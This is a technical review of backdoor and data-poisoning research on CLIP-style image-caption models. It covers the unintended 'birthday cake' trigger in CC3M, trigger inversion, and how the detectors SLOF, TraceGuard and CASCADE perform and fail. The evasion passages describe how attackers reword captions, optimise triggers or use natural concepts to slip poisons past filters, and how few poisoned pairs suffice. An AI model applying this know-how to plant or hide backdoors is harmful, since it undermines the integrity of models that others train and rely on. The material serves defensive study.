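CC3M is a list of web addresses and captions, and its users download the pictures themselves. Some addresses have stopped working, and those pairs drop out. Others return a notice such as "this image is no longer available". Huang and colleagues explain that the missing picture's caption stays in the dataset, so the notice is paired with a description of something else.

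The same notice can appear next to hundreds of unrelated captions, so a model has no fixed output to associate with it. The notice can still get a high outlier score, because few photographs look like a line of text on a plain background. Hundreds of copies are too few to hide it. For a random batch of 2,048 to contain 16 copies on average, enough to fill a neighbourhood, the notice would have to occur about 18,000 times among the 2.3 million pairs.

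The cakes have the opposite structure, with many similar pictures sharing a single caption, "The birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." They appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset, so a batch of 2,048 should contain 0.7 of them on average. About half of the cake pictures therefore have no other cake picture in their batch, which makes them as scattered, for the detector's purposes, as the poisons in a deliberate attack.

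As with any rare subject, a high score also implies that the encoder has placed the picture some distance from similar ones, in this case other birthday cakes. Training might have caused this by pulling all 798 pictures towards one unusual caption, much as it pulls patched images towards captions about bananas. Or the pictures may look unlike the other cakes in CC3M.

The dataset contains 798 of these pairs, but perhaps not all of them ranked near the top. If nearly all of them had high scores, that would suggest the model treats the whole set as special. If only a few did, the cause could be a few unusual pictures.

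There are enough cake pictures to have an effect. The patch attack on the same data needed only 230 pairs, but it used false captions, while the cake caption describes its pictures correctly. The clean-label attack is a closer comparison, and Huang and colleagues used about 1,600 pairs for it.

### What would make the cakes a backdoor

An unintended backdoor forms without an attacker, when a model learns from ordinary data to produce a particular output whenever a small pattern appears, regardless of what else is in the image.

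Suppose a stock-photo agency stamps its logo on every picture and starts every caption with "vector illustration". A model trained on these pairs might classify any photograph with the logo as a vector illustration. This would be an unintended backdoor, because a small logo could make the model misclassify any photograph.

Several other problems in web data can look similar:

- A spurious correlation is a link between a category and something that merely tends to appear with it, such as cows and grass. It usually shifts the model's output a little. One strong enough to override the rest of the image would amount to a backdoor, so the difference is partly one of degree.
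- Duplication is a property of the dataset. A model may memorise a picture it has seen hundreds of times and match it perfectly with its caption, yet behave normally when a piece of that picture appears somewhere else.
- Label noise means captions that do not fit their images, as with the placeholders. It can create a backdoor only if the errors are systematic, so that one visual pattern keeps appearing with one wrong description.

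The cake images are duplicates or near-duplicates with a correct caption, so a model that matches them with that caption is working as it should. They would be a backdoor only if pasting some small part of them onto a picture of a dog made the model ignore the dog. Even that would not be clear evidence of a backdoor if the pasted part were still recognisable as a cake, because "birthday cake" is a reasonable description of a picture that contains one.

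### Searching for the trigger

To test this, Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a trained model to a pattern that produces a chosen output. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, developed it for ordinary classifiers. For CLIP, the search goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a target caption t, here the cake sentence, and calculate its embedding g(t) with the text encoder.
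2. Choose a starting pattern Δ and a starting mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
3. Paste the pattern onto ordinary images x through the mask, as an attacker would, to get altered images x′.
4. Embed the altered images with the image encoder f and measure their similarity to the caption.
5. Adjust the pattern and the mask slightly to increase the similarity, leaving the model itself unchanged, and repeat from step 3.

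A typical objective for such a search is

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i'),\,g(t)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1\;+\;\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m)
$$

The first term needs its minus sign because the search minimizes the whole expression. With a plus sign, the search would push the images away from the cake caption, which could hardly have produced the success rates below. The search must therefore have increased the images' similarity to the caption, however the formula is written.

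The other two terms are penalties, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. The first is the sum of the mask values, which limits how much of the image the pattern can cover. This sum is 256 for a solid 16 × 16 patch and 50,176 for a mask over a whole 224 × 224 image. Without this penalty, the search could cover the entire image with a picture of a cake, which any good model would match with a caption about a cake.

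TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. It favours one compact area over scattered dots. The solid patch has 64 pixel edges along its border, so its total variation is 64, whereas the same 256 pixels scattered separately would have a total variation of 1,024.

Huang and colleagues ran the search on two models, their own and one from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that releases trained CLIP models. The OpenCLIP model has a ResNet-50 image encoder and was trained on CC12M. They pasted each recovered trigger onto ImageNet test images, added the cake sentence to the captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and counted how many images the model matched with that sentence. They also ran a control search with a different target. The table gives the success rates in percent.

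| Model | Cake caption | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' own | 92.38 | 45.37 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on CC12M | 98.92 | 13.09 |

They have released a script for checking the OpenCLIP result. It should give 98.8% on the full ImageNet validation set, according to the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

### Why the control is not enough

The gap between the two columns is large, but the searches differed in their starting points as well as in whether the target had suspicious training pairs. The cake search started from a picture of a cake, which already resembled its target, while the control started from random values. The cake search could therefore have a high success rate even if it barely improved on the original picture. Measuring how often that picture works before any optimisation would test this.

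The target captions also differed in kind. The cake caption is a full sentence from the training data, and a model trained on CC3M sees it 798 times in each pass. Training may therefore have tied its embedding to a particular sort of picture much more firmly than that of an ordinary class caption, which could make it an easier target even if there is no small trigger.

Another problem is that only one caption in the list mentions a birthday cake. ImageNet has no birthday cake class, and its nearest class is probably "candle". If the trigger looks even slightly like a cake, the cake sentence would match it better than captions about dogs or ships, even if the model had learned nothing special about that sentence. Adding "a birthday cake" and "a cake with candles" to the list would show whether the model associates the trigger with this particular sentence or with cakes in general.

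In the control, which used Huang and colleagues' own model, a pattern that started as random values still changed the output to the target for 45.37% of the images. Trigger inversion can therefore find fairly effective patterns without starting from a picture of the target.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) suggests that such patterns are common. Its scan of 56 normally trained models found 315 natural backdoors, or between five and six per model on average. One was a patch of about 22 × 22 changed pixels, a fifth the size of the injected trigger it was compared with. Finding a trigger for the cake caption would therefore be remarkable only if the trigger was unusually effective or small.

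Scanners usually infer a backdoor when they find an exceptionally small trigger, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) explains. A success rate of 98.92% would be striking for a mask that covers 1% of the image, but not for one that covers half of it. Judging whether a trigger is exceptionally small would require recovering triggers for many other captions with the same starting procedure and comparing the mask sizes needed to reach, say, 90% success.

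The results for the two models also fit a simpler explanation. The OpenCLIP model trained on several times as much data as Huang and colleagues' own, so it is probably better at recognising objects. A better model should recognise a pasted cake more often and perhaps be harder to fool with a pattern grown from random values. Consistent with this, the OpenCLIP model's success rate was higher for the cake and lower for the control.

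It is also unclear how the OpenCLIP model would have acquired the backdoor. The 798 pairs are in CC3M, but the model trained on CC12M. Both datasets come from the web and may share these pictures, but someone would have to count them in CC12M before attributing the model's behaviour to them. If CC12M contains exactly the same 798 pairs, they make up less than 0.007% of it.

### When is a feature a backdoor?

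There may be no sharp line between a backdoor and something a model has legitimately learned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, triggers are indistinguishable from natural features. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else could steer models trained on this data towards "cat". But cats could also often wear hats in a dataset nobody had tampered with, so a detector cannot determine whether somebody put the hats there on purpose.

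They also give an example in which nobody altered the data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", which they say would be a backdoor under most definitions. The cake trigger may be similar. In both cases, the added object belongs to the category the model chooses, and the output is wrong only in that it ignores the rest of the image.

The distinction is still useful despite this argument. A defender may care about any small pattern that controls the output, whether or not anyone planted it, because an attacker can exploit both kinds. But the argument does mean that the detector cannot identify backdoors as such. It flags isolated embeddings, and only the assumption that poisons are isolated links its scores to an attack. When the data has no known poison, that assumption no longer provides the link.

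Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use "natural" in a different sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They looked for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in ImageNet and in Open Images, whose labels list the objects in each picture. They drew a graph that links objects appearing in the same pictures, with each link weighted by the number of pictures they share. An object with many strong links, such as jeans, is a good candidate trigger. They then picked classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another, such as guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas.

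The pictures containing jeans became a backdoor only after the researchers changed their labels to a single target class. These relabelled pictures made up 20% of the training data. On Open Images, models trained this way assigned an average of 68% of pictures containing a trigger to the target class, compared with 0% for models without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72%.

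So the study shows only that ordinary datasets contain the material for backdoors, not that they contain working ones. A web dataset could supply the missing step by accident if its captions were consistently wrong, like those of the imaginary stock-photo agency. The cake captions are not wrong, so Wenger and colleagues' results only weakly support calling the cakes a backdoor.

Their tests of existing defences are more worrying. Spectral Signatures, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, found 65% of the relabelled pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. Activation Clustering found 9.7%. Everyday objects can therefore make triggers that are hard to remove, although the tests used supervised classifiers and far more poison than anyone would expect in CC3M.

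### Telling the explanations apart

The models could have learned a backdoor from the cakes, memorised a picture, or only learned to recognise birthday cakes in the ordinary way. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Backdoor | Memorised picture | Ordinary recognition of cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste a new photograph of a different cake onto the test images | rarely works | rarely works | often works |
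| Limit the trigger to about 1% of the image | still works | fails | fails once the cake is unrecognisable |
| Add other captions about cakes to the list | the original sentence still wins | the original sentence still wins | the other captions take many of the images |
| Retrain without the 798 pairs and search again | success drops sharply | success drops sharply | success stays high |

Results could be mixed, since repeated pictures might both strengthen the model's response to cakes in general and teach it a small trigger. The first three tests require no training, so anyone could run them on the released OpenCLIP model by changing the pasted picture or the list of captions.

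The retraining test takes more work but is the only one that would establish whether the 798 pairs are the cause. Khaddaj and colleagues provide a way to measure this. For a feature φ, such as the presence of a certain patch, let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The output could be the margin by which the model prefers the target. The strength of the feature is the change from adding one more example:

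$$
s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)
$$

If the average margin is 1.00 with 100 such examples and 1.02 with 101, the strength at k = 100 is 0.02. To measure this for a real trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled them all as one class, and trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the data. The more triggered images a model had trained on, the more strongly it responded to the trigger. The number of triggered images did not affect its output on clean images.

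They then built a detector on the assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature among those that occur equally often. It estimates how much each training example affects the output on every other example, then looks for a group whose members strongly reinforce one another. In eight CIFAR-10 experiments, its AUC ranged from 74% to 96%. After they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one experiment) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within a percentage point of accuracy on clean ones.

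Training 100,000 CLIP models at 100 GPU-hours each would take ten million GPU-hours, so this detector requires far too much compute for CC3M. But the cake pairs are already known, and a few models would be enough to measure their effect. One could train three models on each of four versions of the dataset, containing 0, 100, 300 and 798 of the cake pairs, and measure how often the trigger works on each model. This would take about 1,200 GPU-hours in total.

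The low counts matter because a backdoor can reach full strength well before the model has seen every example. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, 5% of the data was poisoned, and adding more triggered images to a random half of the dataset made no difference to the backdoor's strength. The strengths estimated from these halves separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of only 60.9%, compared with 99.3% for estimates from random 30% subsets. Removing half of the cakes might also change nothing, because the remaining 399 would still outnumber the 300 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used to plant a backdoor in CC3M.

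A similar experiment with another caption would help show whether the cakes are special. The best choice would be a caption that also appears about 800 times with similar pictures, but whose pictures got ordinary outlier scores. If removing those pairs weakened their trigger just as much, repetition would be the likely cause, and high outlier scores would be of little use for predicting which repeated pictures create a backdoor. No independent group seems to have published such an experiment or a replication of the original cake test.

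## Poisons that do not stand out

An outlier score alone does not establish whether a pair is poisoned or clean. For a backdoor to work, the model has to place triggered images closer to the target's caption than to the other captions on the user's list. Clean pictures of the target also meet this condition, so a triggered image could lie among them with an ordinary k-dist and a SLOF of about 1. Something similar happened in image-only contrastive training, where triggered images mixed with clean pictures of the target. Some attacks isolate triggered images as a side effect, but avoiding this would not weaken the backdoor.

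### What an attack needs from its poisons

Li and colleagues, who developed TraceGuard, argue that an attack depends on the combined effect of many pairs, and that scoring each pair separately cannot limit this effect. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, such as its average preference for "banana" on triggered images. Let ΔJ be the difference in J between a model trained on the clean data and one trained on the clean and poisoned data with the same random choices. The attack succeeds if ΔJ is at least some threshold κ.

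The next step groups the poisons by the patterns they share. A pattern z could be a patch, a phrase or a link between two concepts. To first order,

$$
\Delta J = R + \epsilon\sum_{z\in Z} I(z)
$$

Here ε is the poisoning rate, I(z) is the contribution of the poisons that carry pattern z, and R is everything the approximation leaves out, including interactions between examples. If |R| is smaller than κ, the patterns have to supply the rest. The largest contribution is at least as big as the average one, so

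$$
\max_{z} I(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|Z|}
$$

where |Z| is the number of patterns. With κ = 0.5, |R| = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and a single pattern, the pattern must contribute at least 0.4/0.001 = 400. At a tenth of the poisoning rate it must contribute 4,000.

To see what makes a contribution large, Li and colleagues look at one training step on one linear layer of the model:

$$
I(z) = -\,p_z\,\langle \nabla J,\ \bar g_z\rangle
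\qquad
\langle g_i, g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle
$$

In the left-hand formula, p_z is the share of poisons that carry the pattern, ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, and $\bar g_z$ is the average gradient of the training loss over those poisons. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient. The average gradient is long only if the individual gradients point in similar directions. A hundred gradients of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they all point the same way, but only 0.1 if they are at right angles to one another. The right-hand formula shows that two poisons have similar gradients when the layer receives similar inputs h from them and training pushes its outputs in similar directions δ.

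These formulas do not include the density around a single pair. Each poison can therefore lie in a region of ordinary density and have a modest effect on training, while hundreds of them together change the model.

The argument shows that poisons with low outlier scores can still produce a successful attack, but it does not fully establish that poisons must have something in common. Li and colleagues assume that |R| is below κ, which is hard to check for CLIP because it trains over many steps with a loss that depends on the other pairs in each batch. The bound also shrinks as the number of patterns grows. If 300 poisons carried 300 different patterns, the required contribution in the example would fall from 400 to about 1.3, so the inequality alone does not require poisons to share anything.

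Li and colleagues also class Huang and colleagues' density ratio as a score for single pairs. This is fair for a frozen encoder but less fair for a detector model trained on the suspect data, because its embeddings already reflect the joint influence of the poisons. Even in that model, the joint influence only has to move triggered images towards the target, and it doesn't determine how many clean images are already near the target.

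### Why some poisons have ordinary surroundings

In Li and colleagues' test, the outlier filter missed even the plain patch, so the test can't show which kinds of poison are especially likely to escape it. Their results for two other filters are more useful. One deletes the pairs with the lowest image-caption similarity. The other, VDC, uses a multimodal language model to check whether a text fits its image. Both look for mismatched pairs rather than isolated ones, but the two properties are related, since a false caption pulls a patched deer away from other deer during training. Each table cell gives the percentage of poisons caught, followed by the percentage of clean pairs flagged.

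| Attack | What hides the poisons | Image-caption similarity | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with replaced captions | nothing | 97.4 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 31.0 |
| Shadowcast | plausible text | 0.0 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 23.4 |
| CBV | plausible text | 7.6 / 4.9 | 8.0 / 10.6 |
| BadCLIP++ | an optimised trigger | 26.3 / 4.9 | 89.7 / 31.0 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | poison in the text | 93.7 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 31.1 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | a trigger word and slight image changes | 9.1 / 4.8 | 74.7 / 65.5 |
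| Concept-Guided Backdoor | a concept found in natural images | 7.9 / 4.9 | 14.8 / 10.0 |

When a poisoned image has a plausible caption, training pulls it towards the region where its content belongs, and only the trigger can set it apart. Both filters performed about as badly as chance or worse on Shadowcast and CBV, which attack models that generate text. The clean-label patch was the hardest attack for SLOF on every dataset, which suggests that a fitting caption also makes poisoned pairs less isolated in CLIP.

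A trigger can also resemble the target. An attacker with access to a public encoder can optimise a visual pattern so that the encoder already associates it with the target's captions. The poisoned image then has some of the target's features, and its nearest neighbours may be clean pictures of the target. Chen and colleagues found that image-caption similarity had an AUC above 0.99 on seven attacks but only 0.90 on BadCLIP, which uses an optimised trigger. However, optimising a trigger is not enough to hide it from the outlier filter. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, the filter detected the optimised trigger almost perfectly.

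The outlier filter scores only images, so it is not designed to detect poison in the text. If an attacker pairs unaltered photographs with misleading captions, nothing in the photographs would make an encoder treat them differently from similar clean ones, so the filter should flag these poisons at about the same rate as clean pairs. ToxicTextCLIP, a text-based attack, was easy to find by comparing captions with images, so the weakness comes from scoring images alone. Scoring the captions' density as well may not be enough, because it did no better than chance on the Text-Guided Backdoor with a frozen encoder.

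The trigger may also be a concept that many clean images contain. The poisoned images then lie among clean images of that concept rather than in a sparse region of embedding space. Scoring images by density with a frozen encoder detected the Concept-Guided Backdoor hardly better than chance. Nobody seems to have run SLOF on this attack with a detector model known to have learned the backdoor, so it is unknown whether training would isolate the poisoned images.

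### An attacker who controls the detector's training

Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knows about the filter. This attacker controls the training of the model that supplies the embeddings, and adds a penalty to the loss to lower the SLOF scores of triggered images. With the plain patch as the trigger, the penalty did not make triggered images harder to detect. SLOF's AUC was 100%, compared with 99.86% in ordinary training.

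The test covers an attacker who trains the detector model for the defender or tampers with its training code. Withstanding such an attacker is reassuring, but one who also had that much control over the final model could plant a backdoor in it directly, and no data filter would prevent that.

The test leaves out the attacker in the usual threat model, who can't change the loss but can choose the trigger, the pictures and the captions. The attacker in the test controlled training but used a patch that is easy to detect. A data-only attacker could start from a trigger that resembles the target or from captions that fit the pictures. The penalty did not lower the AUC at all, so the test shows that one method of evasion failed but doesn't show whether a better one would work.

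In the missing test, an attacker would have a copy of the filter and choose the poisoned pairs freely, and the defender would then train the detector normally. Researchers would need to report both SLOF's AUC and the attack success rate, because poisons that evade the filter are harmless if they no longer create a backdoor.

### Comparing neighbourhoods and repeated phrases

TraceGuard looks for relationships between pairs. With a frozen encoder, a poisoned image may lie among ordinary images and its caption among ordinary captions, but the two groups may concern different subjects. To measure this, Li and colleagues find the ten images nearest to image i and average the similarity between its caption and theirs:

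$$
S_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}^{x}(i)}\mathrm{sim}(z_i^t,\,z_j^t)
$$

For a patched deer image with a banana caption, the ten nearest images mostly show deer and have captions about deer. The banana caption might have an average similarity of 0.2 to those captions, compared with 0.7 for a true caption. Another score finds the ten captions nearest to the banana caption and compares their images with the deer image. TraceGuard also calculates how much similarity drops from images to captions. If the deer image has an average similarity of 0.8 to its neighbouring images, the drop is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

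A fourth score, neighbour disagreement, compares two routes through the dataset. One goes from the pair to its image neighbours, then to the caption neighbours of those pairs. The other takes the same steps in reverse order. For a clean deer, both routes end among deer. For the poisoned one, the route that starts with images ends among deer and the route that starts with captions ends among bananas. If P_x and P_t are matrices whose rows hold the weights of each pair's image and caption neighbours, the score is

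$$
D_i=\big\lVert (P_xP_t)_{i}-(P_tP_x)_{i}\big\rVert_2
$$

where the subscript i picks out the row for pair i.

The last two scores are based on phrases in the caption. The first is how often the caption's most common short phrase appears across the whole dataset. The second is the largest increase in $S_i$ from deleting a phrase from the caption. If deleting "banana" raises $S_i$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the increase is 0.4.

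No single score works for every attack. The table shows the percentage of poisons that two scores caught when the threshold flagged 5% of clean pairs.

| Attack | Neighbour disagreement | Phrase frequency |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 16 | 28 |
| Shadowcast | 90 | 2 |
| MP-Nav | 75 | 0 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9 | 100 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 29 | 58 |

Li and colleagues also weakened these five attacks while keeping the number of poisons constant. The versions of BadCLIP, for instance, had success rates of 8%, 35% and 70%. As the attacks grew stronger, the distributions of the relationship scores moved further from those of clean data, as the joint-influence argument predicts. However, the link to the mathematics is looser than this trend suggests, since for the Text-Guided Backdoor the six scores correlated only −0.05 to 0.26 with the estimated influence of individual examples on training.

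Averaging the scores dilutes the one score that exposes a given attack. When Li and colleagues deleted as many pairs as TraceGuard does but chose them by average rank, five attacks still succeeded between 24% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% under TraceGuard's own rules. Searching for related pairs after the first selection also helped on MP-Nav, raising the share of poisons caught from 5% to 100% and cutting the share of clean pairs flagged from 20.1% to 4.4%.

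### What TraceGuard catches and misses

TraceGuard caught 98.4% of poisoned pairs on average, but it also removed 5.4% of clean pairs. After retraining, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. These results are much better than those of any other filter in the comparison, and they include attacks whose individual pairs look normal.

ToxicTextCLIP shows that a filter with high recall can still fail to stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the paper's poisons, but the attack's success rate was 94.0% with filtering and 93.1% without it. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues deleted only the poisons that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean data. Fewer than one in eleven poisons remained, yet the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. Deleting the remaining poisons too reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

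TraceGuard's results against BadCLIP++ contradict each other. In the main comparison, it caught all of the poisons, and the published removal figures imply a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. But on new samples of clean and poisoned pairs, it missed the attack at every rate tested below 5%, while deleting 10% of each dataset. These low rates matter most for web data. Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Detection may depend on which clean pairs are in the sample, and a defender can't check whether their sample is favourable.

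TraceGuard picks a single group of suspicious pairs and doesn't merge groups, so it can miss one attack when it finds another. Li and colleagues put 600 poisons into datasets of 100,000 pairs. When half the poisons came from the patch attack and half from BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patched ones. When they added two more attacks, it caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons and at least 90% of those from each of the other three attacks.

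TraceGuard also deletes pairs from datasets that contain no poison. It deleted the most, 20%, from a dataset that mixed several sources, removing 41.4% of the pairs from CC3M but only 5.7% of those from the COCO validation set, whose captions people wrote for the dataset. If a defender combines scraped and curated data, TraceGuard may therefore delete a large part of the scraped data even when there is no attack.

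Unlike Huang and colleagues' adaptive test, Li and colleagues' covers attackers who can change only the data. These attackers know how TraceGuard works and alter the images, the captions or both. For BadCLIP++, one combination of changes reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Hiding the relationships had made the attack largely ineffective, as expected from Li and colleagues' argument.

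The Text-Guided Backdoor was an exception, and it shows that an attacker can sometimes evade these scores while keeping the backdoor effective. Varying the wording reduced recall from 100% to 12.7%, while the average success rate without a defence rose slightly, from 26.5% to 33.9%. After filtering, the reworded attack had a success rate of 16.5%, compared with 1.6% for the original. Success rates varied a lot between training runs, so the rise without a defence may be chance, but the loss of recall is too large to dismiss.

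### Testing captions against suspected poisons

CASCADE, from Chen and colleagues, tries to find some obvious poisons and then uses their captions to look for the rest. It starts with a consistency score. A frozen CLIP model embeds the image, and part of an image-captioning model turns that embedding into the embedding of a caption that would suit the image, $\hat z^t$. The score compares the image's similarity to this generated caption with its similarity to the caption in the dataset:

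$$
C=\big|\,\mathrm{sim}(z^x,\hat z^t)-\mathrm{sim}(z^x,z^t)\,\big|
$$

Suppose a deer photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to its generated caption and 0.2 to a caption about bananas. The difference, C, is 0.6. An abstract picture fits no caption well, so its similarities might be 0.50 and 0.45, which makes its C only 0.05. Plain image-caption similarity would make the abstract picture look suspicious too.

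CASCADE fits three bell curves to the scores and accepts a pair as clean if the probability that it belongs to the curve with the lowest average is above 0.8. It puts the 100 pairs with the highest scores in the suspected-poison set and leaves all other pairs undecided.

For an undecided pair, CASCADE calculates the nonconformity score α, which is 1 minus the average similarity between its caption and the 100 suspected captions. A low α means that the caption resembles them. Each suspected caption gets an α in the same way, from the other 99. The conformal p-value compares the new score with these:

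$$
p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{\text{new}}\}}{101}
$$

CASCADE labels a pair clean if p is at or below a chosen level, say 0.05. If an undecided caption about a banana has an α of 0.25, and 60 of the suspected captions have an α at least that high, then p = (1 + 60)/101, or about 0.60. The caption fits in well with the suspected poisons, so CASCADE labels it poisoned. If a caption about a deer has an α of 0.70, higher than that of any suspected caption, then p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and CASCADE labels it clean. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the pair is clean, the reverse of what one might expect from an anomaly test.

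This method is attractive because it guarantees that, at a level of 0.05, a poisoned pair has at most a 5% chance of passing as clean. The proof requires exchangeability. Under the null hypothesis, the new poison and the suspected ones must be like random draws from the same distribution, so that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

However, CASCADE fills the suspected set with the pairs whose image and caption match worst, rather than choosing at random, and the undecided poisons are by definition less mismatched. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the set is a good approximation because 92% to 98% of it is poisoned, depending on the attack. But even a set made up almost entirely of poisons may not be exchangeable with the undecided ones. If an attacker has two targets and all 100 suspected captions are about bananas, a poisoned caption about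 an aeroplane could get a p-value of 0.01 and pass as clean. In practice, CASCADE worked well against several targets, with an average AUC of 0.99 for three.

The guarantee also doesn't cover poisons that the consistency score has already accepted as clean, which is the most likely outcome for a clean-label attack. Even among the poisons it covers, a 5% error rate can leave many in the data. In the main tests, 0.5% of about 3.3 million pairs were poisoned, or about 16,500. If all of them reached the second stage, 825 could pass without violating the guarantee, while 300 were enough for Carlini and Terzis to plant a backdoor in CC3M.

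The reported results are much better than the guarantee requires. Across nine attacks, CASCADE had an average AUC of 0.987 and had to flag 5.8% of clean pairs to catch every poison. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 0.12%, compared with 80.4% without a defence. Where the mismatch was weak, much of the protection came from comparing captions. With the consistency score alone, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.3% of the time, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.3%.

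Clean captions about the target also resemble the suspected ones, so the second stage probably deletes many of them. This would barely change average accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A model that could no longer recognise bananas at all would lose at most 0.1 percentage points.

Some of the supporting figures are also hard to believe. The AUCs for the patch and for another attack, mmPoison, match to four decimal places at all five poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. On five attacks, a ViT-B/16's clean accuracy is exactly 4.00 points above a ViT-B/32's. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce either pattern. Given these patterns and the errors in the same paper's results for DAO, CASCADE's numbers need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

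Chen and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 0.3%, and the suspected set might not stay pure at much lower rates. For the patch at 0.5%, 90.7% of the 400 highest-scoring pairs were poisoned and about 37 were clean. If the rate were 0.01%, the same score cut-off would admit about seven poisoned pairs and the same 37 clean ones, so most of the top 100 would be clean.

Deliberately filling 80% of the suspected set with clean pairs harmed the ranking surprisingly little, with the AUC staying above 0.87. It would distort the p-values more. If 80 of the 100 suspected captions are clean, an ordinary clean caption might score lower than half of those 80, which gives it a p-value of at least 41/101, or 0.41. CASCADE would label its pair poisoned, along with most other undecided clean pairs.

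An attacker who knows about CASCADE can make the trigger resemble the target and vary the captions. Chen and colleagues' strongest version of this attack reduced CASCADE's AUC to 0.94 and succeeded 11.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 78.7% without a defence. They suspect that CASCADE remained effective because the attacker optimised the trigger against CLIP's embeddings but not against the captioning model. They did not test an attacker who optimises against both.

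## What changes when the dataset has a billion pairs

LAION-2B-en, a public list of web images with English captions, has 2.3 billion pairs. Huang and colleagues tested their detector on datasets of up to about 12 million pairs, and Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard on at most 591,753. A billion pairs is about 80 times the first number and 1,700 times the second, so any estimate at that scale is an extrapolation. The scoring should scale easily, because a random batch of 2,048 pairs looks much the same whether it comes from a million pairs or a billion. It is harder to train the detector model and to decide how many poisoned pairs left after filtering are too many.

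### The same error rates leave more poison

On CC3M, DAO had to flag 0.28% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of the patched pairs. The table shows what the same error rates would mean for a billion pairs, first with 0.01% of them poisoned and then with only 300 poisoned.

| | CC3M, 0.01% poisoned | A billion pairs, 0.01% poisoned | A billion pairs, 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 230 | 100,000 | 300 |
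| Poisons caught | about 218 | 95,000 | 285 |
| Clean pairs flagged | 6,400 | 2.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Poisoned share of flagged pairs | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Poisons left | about 12 | 5,000 | 15 |

If the poisoning rate stays constant, flagged pairs are no more likely to be clean in the larger dataset, but the number of poisoned pairs that survive filtering rises from 12 to 5,000. A filter would need a recall above 99.7% to leave fewer than 300 of the 100,000 poisoned pairs.

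Checking the 2.9 million flagged pairs by eye, at five seconds each, would take one person about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of work. A large company could afford that, but reviewers would miss invisible triggers and would never see the 5,000 poisoned pairs that the filter missed.

Deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest outlier scores, as Huang and colleagues did on CC3M, would catch more poisons but would remove 100 million pairs. Even then, DAO's AUC of 99.86% for the patch means that up to about 1.4% of the poisons could survive. That is up to about three poisons in CC3M and 1,400 in a billion pairs.

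### Does an attack need a share or a number?

If 5,000 poisoned pairs survive filtering in a dataset of a billion, they make up 0.0005% of it, a twentieth of the 0.01% usually quoted for CLIP backdoors. But 5,000 is nearly 17 times the 300 pairs that were enough to backdoor models trained on CC3M. Whether the surviving pairs are dangerous depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of pairs.

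The main evidence that a backdoor requires a certain number of poisoned pairs, rather than a certain fraction of the dataset, comes from Carlini and Terzis. Their 300 patched pairs worked about equally well among 50,000 pairs and among 3 million. They lacked the resources to train on larger datasets, so they tested smaller subsets of CC3M, and a billion pairs is over 300 times their largest size. Their attack with 75 pairs weakened as the dataset grew, so clean data does dilute a small attack. When they placed those 75 patches at random positions instead of in the same corner of every image, the model did not learn the trigger.

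The number of passes through the data may matter too. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, so 300 poisons appeared 9,000 times. In a single pass through a billion pairs, they would appear only 300 times, and further apart. About a tenth of the training steps on CC3M include a poison with batches of 1,024, compared with about a hundredth for a billion pairs with batches of 32,768. That leaves more clean steps between poisons, during which the model can forget the trigger.

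*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which introduces a caption-poisoning attack, also supports the view that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs rather than a fixed share of the dataset. The researchers kept the poisoning rate constant while they changed the size of the dataset, so larger datasets contained proportionally more poisoned pairs. Attack success rose quickly with size and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed flat if only the rate mattered. However, training on more data normally also takes more steps, which could raise the success rate by itself, and the study's main models trained on only a million pairs.

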